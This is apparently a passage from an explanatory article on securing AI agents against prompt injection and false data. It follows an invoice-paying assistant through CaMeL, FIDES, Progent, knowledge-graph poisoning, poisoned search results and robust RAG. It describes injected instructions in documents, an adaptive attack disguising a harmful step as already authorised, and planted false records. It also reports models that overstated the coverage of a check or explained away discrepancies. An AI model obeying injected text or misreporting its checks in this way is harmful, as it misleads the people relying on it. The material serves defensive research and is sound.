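The second approach limits the consequences if the model is fooled. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this by setting the steps of a task before any untrusted text arrives.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. A planning model reads that request and the company's rules, but no emails or documents, and writes a short program. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and labels every value with its origin.

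| Step | What happens | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the supplier's latest email and its PDF | Supplier |
| 2 | Have an isolated model read the PDF and return the amount | Supplier |
| 3 | Look up the supplier's account number | Company database |
| 4 | Pay the amount to the account | – |

The isolated model in step 2 has no tools and answers only the question it receives, much as in typed extraction. If the PDF contains an instruction to forward the customer list, the isolated model may well try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step for forwarding files.

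A value computed from several others is labeled with all their origins. If the program converted the amount into euros, the result would be labeled with both the supplier and the provider of the exchange rate. Labels also record who may read a value, so the software can block an email to one supplier that contains another supplier's prices.

Just before step 4, the software compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule might require the account number to come only from the company database. Another might accept an amount from the supplier if it is under 10,000 euros. If the employee had asked the assistant to pay "the account on the invoice", the account number would carry the supplier's label and the software would stop the payment. The check doesn't use a model, so no wording in the PDF can override it.

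Narisetty et al. report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded. He et al. measured an average success rate of 1.7% for fixed attacks on CaMeL with Qwen3-4B, down from 33.3%. Some of those successes may be scoring errors, since AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when the defence blocked the action.

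### The Biba rule and FIDES

The principle behind these checks is much older than language models. Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, gives every piece of data and every program a level of trust. Narisetty and colleagues summarise it in two rules, which for an agent amount to this:

level after reading = min(agent's level, level of what it read)

action allowed only if the agent's level ≥ the level the action requires

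Suppose the company's rules have level 2, a known supplier's documents level 1 and a stranger's email level 0, and a payment requires level 2. The assistant starts at level 2, but reading the supplier's PDF lowers it to level 1, so it can no longer pay anyone, even if the PDF is legitimate. If the rule is applied strictly, the assistant can't read an invoice and then pay it unless a trusted person approves. CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models. The isolated model reads the PDF and drops to level 1, while the planning model reads nothing untrusted and stays at level 2.

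*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets an agent keep planning as it works. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the agent has read so far, the software stores it as a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the agent's trust level then drops, and the software blocks later actions that require a higher one.

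FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can contain. If the isolated model may only answer yes or no to "Does this email contain an invoice?", the email's sender controls only one bit. A company could reasonably let the agent act on that bit, even though it comes from an untrusted source, because one bit cannot contain an instruction. The agent would still not be allowed to act on a free-text answer.

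In Costa and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 genuine injections. FIDES reduced this to 21 without its rule checks and to none with them. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but the researchers labelled as untrusted exactly those fields where AgentDojo's attacks could appear. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from, so it may not get the same result.

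### Progent and its replication

Progent controls which tool calls an agent may make and does not track where data came from (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their details. For the invoice, the list might allow the assistant to search for emails from the supplier and look up the supplier's record. Ordinary software blocks any call that does not match an entry on the list.

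The list can change during the task. After the lookup, the language model might propose allowing a payment, or restricting payments to the account on file. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new list permits anything that the old one did not. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once. An email that tricks the language model into adding permission to forward files would therefore need someone's approval to succeed. In tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

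Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, the researchers approved every request automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends on how rarely attacks fooled the language model, and is little evidence of how well the approval step works. When a person reviewed the first list and every later extension, the attack success rate fell to zero.

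Progent also works alongside training. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues replicated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack in which they presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping Progent's language model would permit it.

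| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (team chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably as much because the attack was weak as because the defence was strong. The polite wording aimed at Progent's rules may also have made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. The researchers tried only one handwritten template and did not use a search program to improve it. Excluding Workspace, where the small model ignored the injections even without a defence, Progent reduced average attack success from about 39% to 6%.

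The defence reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. All of the drop in completed tasks came from the chat and workspace tasks. In banking, the setting closest to the invoice assistant, the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with or without Progent.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
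| What limits the agent | A program written before it reads any data | Labels on data and on the agent's own decisions | A list of permitted tool calls |
| Whether the plan can change after reading | No | Yes, but opening untrusted data restricts later actions | Yes, but new permissions need approval |
| Tracks the origin of data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fits an existing agent | No, requires a rewrite | No, requires a new planner | Yes |

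Progent would be the easiest to add to an assistant that a company already uses. But it can't apply the Biba rule directly. It would accept an account number on its list even if the number got there through a stranger's email.

### Tasks that can no longer be done

These systems make agents less able to complete tasks, mainly those where the next step depends on what a document contains. Costa and colleagues measured the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed when it was not under attack.

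| Setting | No defence | Rule checks on a simple agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Both protected agents stopped every genuine injection, but FIDES completed more tasks in three of the four settings. Its completion rate still drops severely in banking, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures were ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up variable names, and a better model makes fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

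AgentDojo may understate the problem for systems that fix the plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. The AgentDyn benchmark has many more such tasks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL completed none of them with any model tested. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each new set of tools, so some of those failures may come from the rules rather than the design.

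Handling an invoice can easily require a change of plan. If the supplier's email contains a link instead of a PDF, or says that a corrected invoice will follow tomorrow, the program written at the start no longer fits, and the assistant has to stop and ask the user.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the stricter systems. Many companies already require a person to approve every consequential action, so an undefended agent that acts alone is the wrong baseline. The paper proposes counting approvals instead. On AgentDojo, even simple label checks cut approvals by up to a third with no loss of completed tasks, because the software can prove that many actions are safe.

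The paper's own agent, Prudentia, knows the rules and takes them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a document. Suppose a clerk receives an email from a colleague listing ten payments. The clerk would otherwise have to approve each payment separately, but endorsing the email covers them all with a single approval. This saves time but makes that one decision more consequential, since the clerk also vouches for any line in the email they missed.

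*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns what normal runs look like, including where each detail of a tool call usually comes from, instead of relying on handwritten rules. It blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. This approach is more flexible than CaMeL but lacks its guarantee, and blocking one legitimate run in 20 would create a lot of work for staff.

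### Instructions that labels miss

Origin checks depend on correct labels. These systems generally trust whatever the user types, so if an employee pastes a supplier's email into a request, the system trusts the supplier's words as if the employee had written them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A developer who forgets one label can therefore undo the protection without noticing.

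A trusted origin also doesn't show that the user wanted a particular value. The company database holds the accounts of hundreds of suppliers, and if an attacker got the assistant to pay the wrong one, the account number would still pass a check on its origin. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a check that considered only origins let through all 50 attacks of this kind. The software also has to compare each value with the user's request, which is hard when the request is vague. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills, because no rule can settle which one the user meant.

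Information can leak without passing through any labelled value. If a program sends a reminder only when a customer's balance is overdue, anyone who notices the reminder learns something about the balance. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system, and Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Blocking them all would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read something confidential.

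### False amounts and slanted reviews

Suppose the supplier bills 1,520 euros for goods that cost 1,250. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help, because the invoice contains none. CaMeL correctly labels the amount as coming from the supplier, but the company's rules have to accept amounts from suppliers so that it can pay invoices. FIDES treats the amount the same way, and Progent allows the payment because the tool and account are permitted and the amount is within the limit. The company loses 270 euros even though no one broke a rule about instructions.

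An instruction in the untrusted text can also make the isolated model return something false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. The summary then goes to the right person through a permitted tool, with the correct label, and the recipient concludes that nothing important happened. A check on actions cannot catch this because the action is the one the user requested.

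Slanted text is even harder to defend against. If the company asks for a ranking of its suppliers, a model has to read and judge their brochures. CaMeL and FIDES can confine that model, and Progent can limit what it does next, but the ranking may still be wrong. Shi and colleagues, like Sequeira and Iqbal, place attacks that change only an agent's text outside their scope. Of the four integrity properties described earlier, these systems mainly protect instructions and data flow, and leave judgement to the model. The company could require a purchasing manager to approve any order based on the ranking, but the manager would start from a ranking the brochures had already distorted.

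## Establishing whether facts can be trusted

To catch the inflated invoice for 1,520 euros, the company has to compare the amount with something the supplier did not write, such as its own purchase order. That comparison helps only if the purchase order is right.

### A false entry in a database

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested how agents respond when a database they rely on contains false facts. The database was a knowledge graph, which stores items and the links between them. It described a large body of software in about 42 million entries, and AI agents query it to learn how the parts of a program fit together. In the main test, a tool returned a record of a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned users' input, and the researchers asked the agents whether the program was protected against SQL injection.

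Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each attempted the task 30 times. One run timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included caveats. If those six don't count as acceptances, that model's acceptance rate falls to 80%. In a test with a false software package, the models accepted the falsehood in all 270 runs.

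Acceptance fell sharply when the researchers asked for a general analysis of the program's security instead. They tried this with only three of the nine models.

| Model | Accepted, yes-or-no question | Accepted, open-ended request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.2% |

A yes-or-no question requires a verdict, and the only evidence available supported "yes". An open-ended request lets the model describe what it found and hedge. Someone who reads a hedged analysis may still believe that the function exists, so the lower figures are less reassuring than they look. The invoice assistant is closer to the yes-or-no case because it must either make the payment or not.

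The models' own knowledge protected them in one case. When the database presented insecure code as the recommended pattern, three models accepted it in only 0% to 20% of runs, because they could tell the code was bad. But they could not tell from general knowledge whether a particular function existed. Three models also rejected every crude forgery but accepted every competent one.

GPT-5.1 rejected the false record in all 30 runs when the researchers pasted it into the message, but accepted it in all 30 when it came from a tool. A company that tests its assistant by pasting in false data could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

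### Whether it was unreasonable to believe the database

Before the researchers added the false record, an agent that searched the database correctly answered that it could not confirm any protection. It was using its evidence properly, and then the evidence changed. A human reviewer with only that tool might well have made the same mistake, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test people. The belief itself is hard to call unreasonable, since an agent that doubted every database entry would be useless. The flat "yes" is easier to criticise, because the agent could just as easily have written "The database lists such a function, but I haven't seen the code", which would have been much safer.

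An AI system's trust in a false source is harder to excuse when the system could find better evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four collections of invented websites, with 15,476 articles in total, so that models could not answer from memory. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The models could keep searching and reading for up to 100 rounds.

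| Reader | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 used its tools 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it, so it barely searched more. The human figures come from a small sample in one of the four collections, but they show that readers could find the truth. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

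Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in more recent systems that search the web and write long reports. One false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. In a separate test of timing, the share was 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing, which left little chance for other evidence to displace it.

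The researchers kept only documents that all five of their checking models had classified as misleading. Three of those models were also used in these systems. They could recognise these particular falsehoods when asked to check, but often failed to do so during a long task. Because the documents were selected this way, this doesn't measure how well models detect falsehoods in general.

### What reduced acceptance

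The agents could write to the knowledge graph as well as read it, often through a shared login. Making their access read-only removed the direct route for planting false entries, whichever model was in use. Read-only access doesn't stop false data from an administrator or from the software that fills the database.

Cross-checking also worked well. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the source code and found no such function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each accepted the false claim in 0 of 10 runs, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in 2 of 8 valid runs. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim. The samples are small, but the result fits Tao and Yin's finding that agents usually recover when they can get fresh, true data.

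The second source has to contradict the false claim clearly. When an agent could consult only work records that did not mention the function, it kept its wrong conclusion, explaining that such records omit some code changes.

Warnings in the system prompt had no measurable effect. In their reasoning, the models acknowledged the instruction to verify tool results, but they still accepted the false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found, by contrast, that prompts asking for verification made models less likely to adopt wrong results from web searches, other agents and code. A likely reason is that the models could answer many of the affected questions correctly without tools, so they had something to compare the results with. Telling an agent to verify a result helps little if it has no other source to check it against.

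Instructions to verify claims are only a partial remedy, even when other sources are available. In one system that Zhu and colleagues tested, such an instruction cut the rate of adopting false conclusions from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. A second agent that checked the finished report, used instead of the instruction, cut the rate to 20–58%. For one model, using both was slightly worse than using either alone, perhaps because the second agent searched the same collection and could find the false documents again.

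When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked models to reconsider whether their data might be unreliable, each model doubted true data exactly as often as false data, so general suspicion is no substitute for evidence. Asking whether an attacker had planted a specific entry exposed the forgery in at least 96.7% of runs, but a company would have to know which entry to ask about.

### Records of where a fact came from

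A company can also judge a fact by where it came from. Several measures record or restrict who can write something, but each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only certain accounts could write the record | Whether an authorised person, or a thief with their login, wrote something false |
| Edit history | When the record changed, and through which account | Whether the change was correct |
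| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key issued exactly this text | Whether the text is true |
| Content credentials | Who signed a picture or document, and which edits they declared | Whether the picture shows what it seems to show |

Edit histories helped in the knowledge-graph experiment when someone had added a new entry, because an earlier snapshot showed that the entry had not existed. But when someone had altered an existing entry, three models that could compare both versions still accepted the false one in 96.6% to 100% of runs, because they took the change for a routine update. A fraudulent change of bank account looks the same in an edit history as an honest one, so the company should still confirm any change with a known contact.

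Digital signatures, like the authentication codes described earlier, stop outsiders from altering or forging a message. Suppose the company receives 10,000 statements that appear to come from its suppliers, and 200 are false. Outsiders forged 120, the suppliers made honest mistakes in 60, and dishonest suppliers or thieves with stolen keys wrote the other 20. Rejecting everything without a valid signature removes the 120 forgeries but not the other 80 false statements, which are all validly signed. The share of accepted statements that are false falls from 2% to 0.8%, a worthwhile gain, but signatures alone can't reduce it further. The inflated invoice for 1,520 euros is among the 80, although its signature would make it hard for the supplier to deny having sent it.

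Content credentials apply signatures to pictures, recordings and documents. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, together with a cryptographic hash of the content. If someone later changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Programs can strip the record out, so a picture without credentials isn't necessarily suspicious. Valid credentials also don't prove that what a picture shows is genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of a forged delivery note as it would any other photograph.

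Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose signing each database entry in a way that links it to the event or source file that produced it. They have not tested this. The signature should expose an entry that someone altered directly in the database, but an entry built from a false source file would still have a valid signature.

Ordinary software should check the signature, because models give weight to unverified claims of origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this effect, and Zhu and colleagues measured a similar one. Their research systems adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time when a document named a prestigious institution and 46.2% when it named an obscure one. The document's style had a larger effect. False claims succeeded 61.0% of the time when written like a research paper, compared with 37.5% when the same claims were written like a social media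 post.

### Agreement among sources

If the company cannot verify a fact at its origin, it can ask several sources and go with the majority. When three independent sources are each right with probability p, most of them are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this is 99.3%. Most of that gain depends on independence.

| Three sources | Chance that most are right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 99.3% |
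| Independent half the time, copies of one origin otherwise | 97.1% |
| Always copies of one origin | 95% |
| Two independent, one under an attacker's control | 90.3% |
| One honest, two under an attacker's control | 0% |

If an attacker controls one of the three sources, the majority is right only when both honest sources are right, which happens 0.95² (about 90%) of the time. That is worse than relying on one honest source, which is right 95% of the time. But the attacker's answer wins only if an honest source makes the same mistake. If no answer has a majority, the company can see that and investigate. An attacker who controls two sources can decide the result.

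The supplier's invoice, its covering email and its customer website may all show 1,520 euros, but they are one source. Some models are poor at telling copies from independent sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often four models accepted a claim after reading news reports of it. The last two rows show the results with an added note about where the copies came from.

| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
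|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three copies, true note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many claims with the true note as with the false one. When the three copies came from three outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of claims and phi4 accepted 90%. The number of outlets affected both models, but repetition affected only phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro should have treated the three copies as one report, but it rejected every claim, including true ones, apparently because it took the note for a warning.

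It is therefore better for software to count the sources. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that records the chain of origins behind each claim and ignores agreement between chains that share an upstream source or a model family. The system correctly withheld extra credit in all eight control cases, which included both kinds of overlap, but it can only detect overlaps that appear in the records.

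A second model that reads the same evidence as the first does not provide independent confirmation. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but omitted important details, such as search limits, from their output. In one test, models acting as verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, but rejected them 90 times out of 90 once the tool's output included the missing details.

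Sources can also mislead without saying anything false. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) shows that a selection of true reports can lead agents to conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Fact-checking each report wouldn't catch this, and a vote among agents is unlikely to help much if they all read the same selection.

### Limiting what a few bad passages can do

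Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. Normally the model reads them all together, so one false passage can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage and software then combines the answers.

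Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and one of ten passages falsely names Mount Fuji. The software extracts keywords from the ten answers, one per passage, and counts each word at most once per answer. With the default settings, it discards any word that appears in only one answer, so "Fuji" is removed and "Everest" remains. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

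For multiple-choice questions the software simply counts votes. An attacker who adds k passages cannot change the result if, among the genuine passages that remain,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k

If six of nine genuine passages support one answer, two support another and one gives no answer, adding a single false passage can at worst narrow the vote to six to three. This holds whatever the false passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

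When one passage in ten was false, Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer at least 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 81% without an attack. For short written answers to questions about the news, the guarantee was 38%, compared with 71% without an attack. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows for, and at most 15% of them succeeded. The guarantee weakens as the number of false passages grows and disappears when half the passages are false.

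RobustRAG gives each passage one vote regardless of its source, so an attacker whose website supplies three of the ten passages gets three votes. It is also suited to questions that a single passage can answer, whereas the invoice assistant has to combine a price from the purchase order with a quantity from the delivery note to get the correct total.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less information. It also gets an answer from each document, but then uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest group of documents without a contradiction, and the main model reads that group together. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, where the top-ranked document contained the attack. The biography results are quality scores out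 of 100.

| Method | News questions, no attack | News questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

These attacks used injected instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts. They also prove that the method almost always excludes every false document if there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are false, and the second model rarely makes errors in detecting contradictions.

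The two teams disagree about search rankings. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Relying on rank is reasonable for a major search engine, at least for breaking ties. A company's internal search tool probably has no such defences, and a high rank there may only mean that a document repeats the words of the question.

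*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts small groups of passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks a group near the centre of the majority, without generating a separate answer for each passage. This method requires more than half of the groups to be free of false passages. Ten passages make 45 possible pairs. If two of the passages are false, 28 pairs (62%) are clean, but if three are false, only 21 (47%) are.

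When a fifth of the passages were false, accuracy on one dataset was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. The proof limits how far false passages can shift the combined meaning, but it does not guarantee that the answer stays correct, because two invoices that differ only in the account number mean almost the same thing by this measure.

Attackers who coordinate their sources remain a problem. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence that searches for fresh evidence on each candidate answer, but it leaves to future work the problem of attackers who also plant evidence for those searches. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites a study in which false sources that agreed with each other got past 70.3% of audits by groups of agents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that failed against an attacker who had merely read its specification.

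### Tampered sensors

Someone can falsify a sensor reading by changing the number after the measurement, by altering the device, or by altering the thing it measures. A digital signature from the sensor protects only against the first. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings. A signed timestamp would expose an old recording, unless the attacker also controlled the device that signs.

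Using several sensors can limit the effect of a false one if the software combines their readings well. Suppose three thermometers in a cold store read 4.1, 4.3 and 12.0 degrees because someone has tampered with the third. The average is 6.8 degrees, and the attacker can move it as far as they like. The median is 4.3, and it stays between the two genuine readings whatever the third thermometer shows. An attacker who controls two of the three can set the median too.

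Software can also check whether readings fit together. If 500 kg of goods entered the warehouse and 200 kg left, the stock should weigh 300 kg more. If someone changed only the first figure, to 450 kg, the readings would disagree by 50 kg. If they also changed the increase in stock to 250 kg, the readings would pass the check, so the company should make sure that no single person or program can alter all the figures.

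Models may overestimate what a check covers. In one task in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an assistant had to reconcile peaks in heart rate with location data and a log of symptoms. Some models ran a tool that checked only whether the times matched, then reported full confidence in the data. Others explained away the discrepancy by suggesting the person was probably travelling. Nobody had tampered with the data, but an attacker could exploit the same behaviour.

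If each carton weighs 12 kg, the warehouse scale should show 456 kg for 38 cartons and 480 kg for 40. A dishonest driver could pass off 38 cartons as 40 by adding 24 kg of bricks. A second scale would also show 480 kg, however well the company protected it, because it would weigh the bricks too, but a clerk who counted the cartons would find 38.
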